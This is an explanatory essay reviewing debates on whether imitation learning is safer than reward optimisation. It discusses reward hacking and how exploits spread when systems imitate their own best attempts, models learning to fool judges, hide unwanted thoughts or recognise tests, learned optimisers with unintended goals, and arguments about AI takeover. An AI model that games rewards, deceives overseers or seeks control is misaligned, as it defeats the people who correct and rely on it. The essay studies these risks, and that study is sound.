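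The new summaries contained no new human judgements, and Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods should give the same result under idealised conditions. In practice, online training did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they varied the amount of data.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn this simpler task from a small amount of data, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose summaries the network scores highly. Offline training has to find the more complicated policy directly. In a maze, for instance, a network can learn to judge routes from a few examples, because a good route is one that reaches the goal without crossing a wall. To learn the best move by imitation, it needs examples from every square.

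Swamy and colleagues tested this on tasks where writing a summary was about as hard as judging one. When the summaries had only two words, the advantage of online training shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when the score measured overlap with a particular reference summary, because a judge would then need to know the reference, and a network that knew the reference could write it out.

This weakens the argument from information, because the online method produced a clearly better model without adding any information about what people prefer. Counting bits measures what enters training, but a model may need a lot of computation to use what its data already imply. The online method's advantage also depends on the judge being right, since a faulty judge can lead to reward hacking.

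### Can an imitator keep learning?

People surpass their teachers partly by continuing to learn. A scientist can spend 20 years developing ideas that no teacher had. Byrnes argues that imitation cannot give this ability to a network whose weights no longer change.

Byrnes considers a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. Engineers record the whole process, train a transformer to predict each action, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The transformer may well imitate a beginner or an expert, but to keep improving as the original program would, it would have to simulate the effects of millions of weight changes using only the temporary calculations it makes while running. Byrnes thinks a real transformer could not do this, although an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could, by working out the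 original program's learning algorithm and running it.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to science. Suppose a company removes all linear algebra from a language model's training data, then gives the finished model several textbooks on the subject to read. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the books do not cover. Each concept depends on others, and a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps towards understanding before it writes the next token.

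Some researchers reply that the model could write notes. It can turn the results from its last layers into text, which its first layers read when it produces the next token, so a long chain of notes allows many more sequential steps. The model could explain each new concept in the way it finds easiest to use, and reinforcement learning could reward helpful explanations. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more text to understand, and that a model that could not understand the original textbook in one pass through its layers would have the same trouble with its own explanations.

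Notes can also hold less information than weights. At about 16 bits per token, a million tokens of notes can hold at most 16 million bits. The Oxford essay puts the capacity of GPT-4's weights at about 30 trillion bits, nearly two million times as much. But a model that already knows most of mathematics might need only a few new ideas to make progress, so this comparison does not establish how much a model can learn through notes.

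In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an imitator can do better than the behaviour it learned from. They recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement-learning programs on many small tasks, from early failures to eventual success. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the preceding history. To predict well, the transformer had to learn how behaviour improves from one episode to the next.

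With its weights frozen, the transformer improved by trial and error on tasks it had not seen, and it needed less experience than the programs it had imitated. In one test, it chose among ten levers. Rewards came mostly from odd-numbered levers during training and mostly from even-numbered ones during testing. The transformer did better after this reversal than a system trained by reinforcement learning to adapt. A transformer that imitated only expert behaviour did badly, so the improvement depended on imitating the process of learning.

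Laskin and colleagues therefore showed that imitation can teach a frozen network to learn something new, although the amount was small. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. Identifying one of the 6,561 possible arrangements takes about 13 bits of information. Byrnes doubts that such results would extend to learning a new field. Discussing later work of this kind, Byrnes proposed a harder test, in which the recorded histories are cut off before the original program has mastered its task, to see whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything in those histories.

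Engineers can also let the weights change, for example by regularly retraining a model on its own discoveries. Byrnes does not count this as imitating a learner, because the improvement comes from the training loop around the model. He expects that AI will need this more open-ended kind of learning to develop whole new fields, and he considers the optimisation involved dangerous.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

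Language models can go beyond what people have already worked out, which disproves the strongest version of the ceiling claim. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

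Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

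No human demonstrator had proved either result, so the systems that found them were not simply reproducing a known solution. They were not pure imitators either, because their models had learned from human mathematics and then gone through reinforcement learning. They also used a great deal of computation while working on the problems. OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, for which the credit is disputed, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), a Live Science report. That is roughly 100 years of work for a single agent. People contributed too. Levent Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

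Mathematics is also the kind of field where Byrnes would expect language models to do best, because there is a large body of human work to imitate and a computer can check proofs exactly. The results therefore do not show how well the same methods would work in a field without reliable checks, or in one where people have written little.

Byrnes also distinguishes new results from new concepts. Byrnes remarked that mathematicians could quickly understand an earlier AI result in geometry using ideas they already had. At least one of the autumn proofs partly fits this description. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly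 credited the earlier human work on which it relied. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this doesn't show that the AI's contribution was minor.

The systems also weren't mainly searching for counterexamples, which can require less theory than a general proof. The LessWrong writer djbinder found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

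To isolate what imitation contributes, researchers would need to compare a model that had only imitated human text with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning, giving both the same proof checker, number of agents and computing time. Small differences in reliability could decide the outcome. If a proof needs 1,000 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that is right 99.99% of the time completes it nine times in ten. A proof checker would narrow this gap by catching errors early, so that the weaker model could retry one step instead of starting again. If the imitator also found the proofs, its knowledge of human mathematics and a large search would have been enough without reinforcement learning.

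## Why might imitation be safer than direct optimisation?

A system that copies familiar behaviour should seldom do anything unexpected. Most arguments for the safety of imitation start from this idea, but their strength depends on whose behaviour the system copies. An argument that works for a system copying careful people may fail for one copying its own highest-scoring attempts.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

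In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), the AI safety researcher Sam Marks illustrates the idea with two ways to get a picture of a cat. The first uses a classifier, a network that recognises what a picture shows, and keeps adjusting an image to push the classifier's "cat" score as high as possible. The result would be a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that scores very highly but doesn't look like a cat. The second trains a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, on many captioned pictures. Asked for a picture with the caption "cat", the model would produce a normal-looking cat.

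The classifier learned from real photographs, so its scores are only reliable for similar images, and strong optimisation moves the image away from that range. Marks worries that a powerful agent maximising a score would likewise push the world into states where the score is unreliable. A return-conditioned policy trained on human attempts works more like the generative model, with the requested score in place of the caption.

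Human demonstrations also reflect values that the score leaves out. In Marks's example, people who demonstrate a task never knock over a vase, because they know that nobody likes broken vases. If the score measures only whether the agent finishes the task quickly, an optimiser will knock over a vase whenever that saves time. An imitator will rarely do so, whatever the score rewards, because none of its examples show it. It will also rarely hack the reward, as long as the demonstrators did not cheat.

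A score specifies the goal but not the method. A simulated robot rewarded for reaching a distant point might walk there, or might exploit an error in the physics simulator that throws it across the map. Training the robot to imitate recordings of a person walking would constrain almost every movement.

Imitation also avoids dangerous trial and error during training. A reinforcement-learning agent that learns by acting may have to break vases to discover that they break, whereas an imitator learns from a record and already has some competence when it first acts. Marks points out that every method, including value-based ones, has this advantage if it learns from a fixed record. The advantage ends when the system starts to learn from its own new attempts.

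The main objection is that an imitator can wander into situations that its demonstrators avoided. People who never come close to hitting a vase don't show how to recover from a near miss, so an imitator that gets too close has little guidance, and one mistake can lead to another. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving familiar territory at each step, it will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step tasks. A planner would cope better if it had an accurate model of how vases fall and an objective that penalised breaking them.

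Marks replies that generative models tend to fall back on ordinary behaviour when the input is strange. In 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when people gave it gibberish, and the language model GPT-3 treated nonsense as normal text to continue. Marks calls this weak evidence that an imitator would act predictably and safely in a new situation, even if not competently. The evidence is weaker still for agents that act in the world, because ordinary behaviour can be dangerous in unusual conditions, such as driving at a normal speed on an icy road.

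A commenter on Marks's post noted that ordinary steps can also add up to a very unusual plan. An agent that manages a company's money might borrow a little more each day, as a human manager sometimes would, and end the year with debts that no human manager would accept. Selecting for high scores at every step makes this worse. If a system chooses from the top tenth of human-like actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times more likely than it was among people. If the system chooses from the top tenth of whole attempts instead, the sequence can become at most ten times more likely.

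The approach also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if they do it badly. Marks thinks this is plausible for tending a kitchen, writing economics papers or running a company, but less so for managing a smart power grid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works for more tasks, because people only have to judge the results.

These advantages come from the people who supplied the examples, and from how tightly those examples constrain what the system does, rather than from the imitation loss itself. If developers trained a policy by reinforcement learning and then cloned it perfectly, the clone would be just as dangerous as the original. Using reinforcement learning to reward a policy for matching human demonstrations would push it towards the same behaviour as cloning.

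### How quickly would an exploit spread?

A system that imitates people cannot do much better than the best of them unless it also learns from its own attempts. Marks accepts that this will produce new behaviour, and that a system that learned this way for long enough could come to treat broken vases, reward hacking and deception as normal. But Marks expects the change to be gradual, because a newly discovered exploit is rare in the data and the system will at first use it only occasionally, or for only part of an attempt. This would give people time to notice the exploit and give it low scores before it became common.

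In the comments on Marks's post, a critic argued that one very high-scoring attempt might be enough to change the system's behaviour. The critic compared the system to a mouse in a maze where experimenters move the food. A mouse that relies on habit keeps going back to the old place for a while, but a mouse that has learned a map of the maze can switch after finding the food once. A large transformer trained on whole trajectories also learns how its environment works, so it might switch just as quickly.

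Marks answered with an example in which a system stores its last 10,000 attempts and imitates the 500 that scored highest, one of which used an exploit. A policy that always used the exploit would be a terrible model of the other 499, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

The critic replied that the surprise could change the target. Suppose scores have averaged 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and one attempt then scores 10,000. A sensible learner would conclude that it had been badly wrong about what scores were possible. Its estimate of a top-5% score might rise enormously, and its behaviour would change to match. Marks responded that a separate program reads the target from the stored attempts, so the network does not estimate it. The network learns to act as the system acted in past attempts that got such a score, rather than trying to make that score as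 likely as possible.

Marks seems to be right about this algorithm, but the protection depends on the selection rule. If the user asked for the highest score on record, as Chen and colleagues did in Breakout, the exploit would be the only example of how to get it, and a perfect imitator would use it every time.

Even with Marks's rule, "gradual" may mean only a few rounds of training. Suppose the exploit always gets a top score, and the system imitates perfectly and makes 10,000 new attempts before each round.

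| Batch of 10,000 attempts | Attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second | 20 |
| Third | 400 |
| Fourth | 8,000 |
| Fifth | 10,000 |

If reviewers read 100 random attempts from each batch, they have an 18% chance of seeing the exploit in the second batch and a 98% chance in the third. They would probably find it just before most attempts used it. If they read the highest-scoring attempts instead, they could catch it in the first batch, provided they recognised it as cheating.

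Reward-maximising training can also strengthen rare behaviour gradually, but it differs more from imitation when an exploit scores far above everything else. Under a plain policy gradient, an attempt that scores 10,000 gets a hundred times the weight of one that scores 100, although many practical algorithms rescale or cap the scores. Imitation that selects attempts by rank gives both attempts equal weight if it selects them. Run-time search may adopt the exploit without warning, because it can choose it as soon as its model predicts a high score.

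The critic also pointed out that a language model can learn of an exploit without discovering it by chance. Someone could tell it about a secret room in a video game, or it could read about a serious security flaw in widely used software, such as the Log4j vulnerability. More capable models also learn more from each example, so an exploit could spread faster in a later model than in an earlier one. Marks concedes that cheating and honest work may require very similar behaviour. For a coding agent, editing a test and editing the program are almost the same skill.

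Marks proposed experiments to measure how much warning people would get. In one small simulated world, an agent has to water tomatoes, but it can inflate its score by putting a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. Researchers would first train the agent on honest demonstrations and then let it learn from its own attempts. People would have a chance to step in if it began by wearing the bucket for a few steps at a time, but not if it soon wore the bucket throughout almost every attempt.

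### Can people predict what an imitator will do?

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) gives a more general reason to expect predictable behaviour. An amortised system can only generalise from its training data, so what it does in new situations is "likely to concentrate around previous behaviour". If dangerous actions are very rare in the data, a bigger and better-trained model should match that rarity more closely and become safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralisation, in which the model gives dangerous actions more probability than the data support. Developers could therefore make a system safer by improving its data as well as its reward.

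Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The training data contain no such book, only present-day guesses about its contents. The better the model imitates its data, the more faithfully it will reproduce those guesses, so its output is predictable but isn't the textbook the user asked for. The model might produce a correct answer by generalising wrongly, but improving it should make that less likely.

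One commenter on Millidge's post objected that "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling!" A perfect planner's decisions also form a distribution, and a system that imitated them accurately would be as dangerous as the planner. Another commenter replied that Millidge's claim is not empty, because it rules out the textbook from 2100. Both points seem right. Once the dataset is fixed, the claim restricts what a good imitator will do, but we can't conclude anything about safety from it without knowing what the dataset contains.

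This matters most when the system generates its own data. Developers can then use extra computation to collect more attempts as well as to fit existing ones better. With unlimited attempts, the record could contain every exploit that a direct optimiser would find. A commenter on Millidge's post asked whether removing all the bad attempts from such a record would be any easier than keeping a search away from bad plans. The objection is much weaker for a system that learns only from a fixed collection of human work.

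Millidge also expects scaling laws to help with prediction. These formulas relate a model's average prediction error, or loss, to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. But they describe performance on data like the training data, and another commenter doubted that they could predict anything precise about unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page summarises research that found that large generative models combine "predictable loss" with unpredictable specific capabilities and outputs.

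A model with a low average error can still fail in rare situations. If one situation in 100,000 offers a chance to cheat, a model that always cheats there may have almost the same average error as one that never does. Small differences inside a model could also matter. Marks imagines a network that imitates people by planning three actions ahead, and a slightly different network that plans four. The second network might make choices that people find hard to anticipate, although Marks doubts that they would look very strange.

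If developers add best-of-N sampling or another search method to a predictable model, the model's usual behaviour becomes a poor guide to what the finished system will do.

### Would a good imitation of a human ever take over?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an imitator of humans is aiming at a safe target. Their argument concerns one outcome, in which an AI gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. It runs as follows:

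1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not do this.

On this view, making an imitator more capable makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe, because it behaves more like a person. Cohen and Hutter consider some other kinds of AI dangerous, but they think anyone who expects an imitator of humans to cause extinction needs an unusually careful argument. They answer six attempts at such an argument, most of which involve a part of the system that pursues its own ends.

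Critics reply that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so the absence of takeovers does not show that people would refrain if they could. The training data therefore contain no examples of how people act when they could overpower everyone else. The cloning loss does not directly measure what an imitator would do in that situation, which depends on how the imitator generalises.

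Defenders of the argument say its second premise still holds despite this objection. Most people, however powerful they became, would not want human extinction, because it would kill their own family and friends. People also tend to care less about extra wealth as they get richer. Someone who suddenly received $10 million would probably not risk much of it for a chance at $10 trillion. A faithful imitator would share this caution, so it might never get close to total control. Defenders add that people usually gain power gradually, and that many separate imitators would limit one another.

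The critics find the claim about motives too generous. One critic would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, if they could keep and spend it. People may also gain power gradually only because they have no faster way. This critic still agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because they expect imitators to be weak. Weakness would be a poor guarantee of safety in the long run, since developers keep trying to make their systems more powerful.

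The objection weakens the claim that an imitator would not seize power more than the claim that it would not want everyone dead. But rare motives could matter for the second claim too if developers ran many copies. If one person in 1,000 would use overwhelming power to do something terrible, a perfect imitator of the whole population would do so at the same rate, and the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent cases would be 63%. Developers could lower the risk by choosing their demonstrators carefully.

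Human behaviour is also an imperfect target for preventing lesser harms, because people lie, steal and cheat. And the argument gives little reason to think that systems which repeatedly imitate their own successes are safe. In the earlier tampering example, ten rounds of selection raised the rate of tampering from one in 1,000 attempts to nine in ten. By then the system would be a poor imitation of the people it first learned from, because it had been learning from its own recent behaviour instead.

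### Does superintelligence require direct optimisation?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes accepts that today's language models are fairly mild but argues that this offers little hope for the future. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it helps, without caring whether anyone lives or dies.

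Byrnes argues that an AI could not run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. One is imitation of skilled humans, which is mild because most humans are not ruthless. The other is *consequentialism*, in which the system prefers some futures over others and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and Byrnes calls them ruthless by default. An AI whose objective is to make a person happy might drug them, and an AI given a rule against lying might learn to avoid getting caught instead.

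Byrnes therefore argues that if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and someone will eventually build it by another method that relies on consequentialism. If someone does find a way to take language models that far, it will be by adding consequentialism to them. He concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless in either case unless researchers first discover how to prevent that ruthlessness.

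Byrnes tests the claim about imitation by asking whether millions of language models, sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would create whole new fields of science, as humanity did. Byrnes thinks current models could not. A modified system that could would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or its errors would build up. Byrnes argues that it would have to choose ideas by whether they worked. As the models learned more from the ideas chosen this way, the original human text would influence them less.

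#### Are there only two routes?

Several commenters doubted this. One pointed out that people learn a lot just by noticing when something surprises them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes answered that surprise improves a person's beliefs about the world but does not determine what they should do. Another suggested that a model could reason for a long time, write down its best conclusions and train on them. Byrnes expects such a model to train on its mistakes too, become more confident in them and gradually get worse. Neither answer proves that no other route exists, and Byrnes relies partly on the lack of any other known plausible approach.

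#### Could training keep human-like restraint?

Humans are consequentialist enough to build a civilisation, but most are not ruthless. A system that began by imitating people might therefore learn to pursue goals as a decent person does. One commenter on Byrnes's post put the chance of this at over 50% for AI at roughly human level, and was somewhat less confident about superintelligence. Developers would train the model to have a good character and repeat that training as it learned new things. The model would also interpret new experiences in light of the values it already had.

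Byrnes thinks that repeated character training would gradually stop working. As he understands the method, it relies on a pattern in human writing where honest behaviour usually follows a promise to be honest. If everyone on the internet had lied straight after making such a promise, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model's weights moved from those it learned from human text, the less reason there would be to expect the pattern to hold. Developers could instead use a separate, unchanging model to judge the trained model's behaviour, but under strong optimisation the trained model would learn to fool the judge. Weak optimisation might not be enough to reverse the drift.

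Another commenter argued that social pressure made humans kind, because pretending to care about people is hard work and others often see through it, and that it could do the same for AI. The commenter added that developers can watch an AI far more closely than people watch one another, and can inspect its internal workings. Byrnes replied that a capable system could easily keep up a pretence and could learn to recognise when people were testing it. If developers trained it against a detector of bad thoughts, they might teach it to hide them. Byrnes also attributes human kindness to innate drives that evolution produced, and developers do not yet know how to build equivalents. He believes a solution probably exists and is looking for one.

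#### What would count as evidence?

Byrnes published the argument in February 2026. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. So in at least one field, systems built on language models have gone beyond what people had worked out. This weakens any version of the argument in which imitation-trained models stay close to human knowledge even after reinforcement learning. The proofs do not meet the sealed-box standard, because the systems started with centuries of human mathematics and people helped direct some of the work.

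When a commenter asked Byrnes what would change his mind, he said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights, and the model was not ruthless. He would probably be confused by a mild model whose written reasoning no longer resembled any language after extensive reinforcement learning. He might also be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original model had almost no chance of reaching, however cleverly researchers sampled from it. He would not consider the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning decisive.

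#### Is it worth relying on imitation for longer?

If Byrnes is right, imitation could still be the safer choice until someone builds a superintelligence. But some researchers argue that a model trained without reinforcement learning would have to be much more intelligent to be equally useful. If much of the danger comes from how intelligent a model is, this could cancel out the safety benefit of avoiding reinforcement learning. These researchers would rather keep the safer kinds and avoid those that reward a model for strategies people cannot understand, or for exploiting how it is scored.

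Relatively harmless language models could also help researchers make later systems safe. Byrnes is sceptical, because people could already be doing this work and mostly choose not to. He estimates that perhaps a thousand times more money and effort go into making reinforcement-learning agents more powerful than into making them safe, and he sees no reason why using language models for the research would change that.

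## Does imitating goal-directed people produce a system with goals of its own?

In 2019, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, who both write about AI safety, argued online about whether a good copy of a goal-directed person must itself be goal-directed. Shah had offered imitation as an example of how to build an agent that isn't. Dai replied that if the person has a goal, the imitator can predict what that person will do in a new situation only by working out what would serve the goal, as the person does. Dai added that an imitator that couldn't do this would be more like a tool than an agent.

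Suppose a system is trained to imitate a programmer who is trying to make a program run faster. It can copy the programmer's habits on familiar code. But if the code is in a language that isn't in its training data, it has no habits to copy, and it will match the programmer only if it finds out what is slow and looks for a way to speed it up.

Shah agreed that an imitator of people would be goal-directed to the extent that people are, but he distinguished having a goal from adopting someone else's. If Shah drops goal X for goal Y and an AI assistant switches with him, the assistant was aiming at whatever Shah wanted, not at X itself. It therefore had no reason of its own to gather resources for X or to stop Shah from changing course.

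A commenter asked whether this assumes that the assistant keeps learning from Shah. If developers train a network while Shah pursues X and then freeze its weights, it will probably keep pursuing X after Shah has stopped. Shah accepted this, and also that current methods handle new situations badly. An ideal imitator that came across a kind of resource nobody in the record had seen would check what the person wanted done with it. A network trained in the usual way would extrapolate, and might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody could have it. Shah wrote in the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that it isn't clear whether an imitator counts as goal-directed, because the goal behind its actions comes from another agent.

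### Planning without wanting

The phrase "goal-directed" covers three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The system behaves as if it had goals.
- It contains planning machinery, which compares possible actions by their likely results.
- That machinery serves goals of the system's own, which stay in place even when the person it is imitating would want something else.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that behaviour alone cannot show that a system contains planning machinery. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, not the cap. A network could likewise behave purposefully by using many learned reactions, without searching.

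A system that can plan doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. A detective can work out where a thief will hide the jewels without wanting to steal them. An imitator might similarly plan on behalf of whichever person it is imitating, with a different goal each time. Dai's argument makes planning machinery likely in an imitator that handles new situations well, but it gives no reason to expect goals beyond those of the people it imitates.

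Even if a network has a fixed goal, good behaviour in training is not enough to tell us which goal it is. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to find doors, or to find red things. Both goals produce the same behaviour until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

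Cohen and Hutter's main argument is that an AI takeover would be a poor imitation of any human, and they answer six objections to this argument. The debate is about what training should produce in theory, rather than what researchers have found inside networks.

### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued as follows:

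1. A flexible network that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process that produces them, and that process involves planning.
2. The network probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan towards ends that people don't share, and such a planner could be dangerous.

Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a certain distance ahead, whose planning the network might learn without learning the limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and noted that small errors might be harmless and that developers could choose networks that are bad at planning.

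Krueger later explained that the worry is about superhuman planning. "Do this in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", because the human version includes habits, shortcuts and mistakes. Cohen and Hutter describe how this could end in disaster if the network fits the simpler rule to some of its examples. When asked to act in a similar situation, it would then pursue the goal in the best possible way, which for many goals means first taking control of humanity so that nobody can interfere.

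Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. A few kinds of decision might happen to look perfect in the data, but the network has to fit all of the data, and it would be clumsy to suppose that people plan like humans except in three special situations where they plan perfectly. They add that the objection relies on two different ideas of competence. It requires careful human work to look enough like perfect planning to mislead the network, but it also requires perfect planning to include taking over the world, which no human has ever done.

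The reply depends on the training signal penalising a planner for being better than the human. It does, and the earlier chess example shows how strongly. The players there found the best move 40% of the time and chose each of six bad moves 10% of the time. Suppose a network gives the best move a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% among the bad ones. Its average extra loss per move, compared with a perfect imitator, is the KL divergence between the players' choices p and its own probabilities q:

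$$\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.99}+0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.01}\approx 3.0\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose that perfect planning really is simpler, by 100 bits of description. A learner that weighs simplicity against fit by the standard rules of probability would start out favouring it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and about 33 moves would cancel that advantage. Real networks don't follow these rules exactly, but they train on vastly more than 33 examples, so the reply looks strong for ordinary human data.

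Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument" but wasn't sure it was decisive. Networks often seem to learn in sudden jumps and refine what they have learned afterwards. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Hubinger and colleagues expect something similar of learned planners, which might become good at pursuing a rough substitute for the intended goal before they pursue the goal itself. Such a period should matter less with pure imitation, because nobody carries out the actions a network predicts while it trains on a fixed record. It would still matter if the planner could use the time to protect itself from further training.

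The penalty also has a weakness, because the network can learn that people plan within limits only from examples in which someone could have served a goal by going further and didn't. Human records contain many such examples. Programmers go home with bugs unfixed, and bakers who want more customers don't sabotage rival bakeries.

### Does a good predictor need a part that pursues goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made a different argument in 2008. It concerned proposals for an AI that would only answer questions and so, its supporters thought, would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need goals in order to decide how to think, for example which information to look for and which methods to try. Cohen and Hutter set out the version that applies to imitation:

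1. Imitating a person means predicting what that person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first taking complete control of humanity and all available resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this, and do it.

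Yudkowsky's later post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives a reason to think that such a part could be very capable. Predicting what someone writes can be much harder than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by its factors, but a perfect predictor that had read only the product would have to factor it. Better prediction therefore continues to lower the loss even after the network passes human ability. A commenter who raised the factoring problem concluded instead that no realistic network will get anywhere near perfect prediction, so the ideal is a poor guide to how capable real networks will become.

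Yudkowsky's point is compatible with the chess calculation, because training rewards the network for knowing more than the players but penalises it for playing better than they do. The commenter who raised the factoring problem also observed that text which manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because no source in the data would have produced it.

Cohen and Hutter concentrate on the last two steps. Accurate prediction is a short-term goal that ends once the prediction is made, so a long campaign for control would not serve it. They also doubt that the attention director would represent its choices as affecting the world. To pursue a goal, it needs some model of what its choices do. In a simple model, they affect only the computation and, through it, the accuracy of the prediction. In a more complicated model, the computation runs on a physical computer on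 Earth, and unusual computations might disturb things outside it. Both models fit everything the director has experienced, because hardware makers work hard to prevent such disturbances and none of its choices has visibly caused one. It should therefore use the simpler model, which gives it no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model needs extra information, even if an imitator of people must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers. To compare its options, the director has to predict the results of choices it will not make. That requires a rule linking every possible choice to the state of one particular machine, and a description of what actually happens on Earth doesn't contain one.

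This reply is persuasive for a network that trains on a fixed record, because its prediction of one word doesn't affect the next word it receives. The reply is less persuasive once the network writes its own text and uses tools, because its earlier words and the results of its commands then become part of its input. Language models are also trained on text about how people train and run language models, which should make the complicated model easier to find. But neither of these facts makes the goal of accurate prediction last longer.

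Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2016 that the goals could come from outside the system. A good predictor considers many explanations of its data. One possible explanation is that intelligent beings in some other world are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor will come to rely on them. They could then influence our world with a well-timed false prediction. Christiano thinks this argument is only possibly correct. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation without the beings would be simpler and fit the data just as well. If the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe that such beings were behind their own experiences too.

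### Does a simulated plan become an action?

Yudkowsky's shortest argument, a single sentence from January 2023 that Cohen and Hutter cite, is that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which steps will achieve a given end), then the ability to do those things exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter add that this would lead to catastrophe if the planning part discovered that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends.

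The first objection is that predicting people requires only the human kind of planning, which is a bit lazy and fairly good. The second is that a plan is not an action. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose it works out how someone could get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. The plan is only a set of values in memory until something sends the emails. The routine could act directly if the available actions were to write values into that same memory, but simulating a human planner doesn't require posing that problem.

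The distinction is sound, but many imitators are connected to software that acts on their predictions. Suppose an agent imitates a company's purchasing manager. The network works out that the manager would now order parts from a supplier, so it predicts an email placing the order, and the software sends it. The simulated plan has determined what the agent does. That plan serves the manager's purposes, so Cohen and Hutter are right that the argument does not establish that the system has goals of its own. But planning towards someone else's goals still has real effects, and an agent that faithfully imitated a fraudster would commit real fraud.

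The essayist Gwern Branwen described another route in a 2022 story, in which a model comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a tale about an AI that conquers the world, then continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter think the model would normally give more weight to the true explanation of its data, that people on Earth wrote it. They accept that someone could set up such a story deliberately, as happened with ChaosGPT, a language-model agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity. Even then, they say, the model would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work.

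That reply limits the model to what human authors can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a predictor could exceed the abilities of the people in its data, for example by predicting the work of more capable people who might exist under some condition. It still could not produce anything beyond the ability of every conceivable human. If the model had access to tools, writing a story about a rogue AI could also cause harm well short of conquest, because a competent human author can describe many damaging actions that would work.

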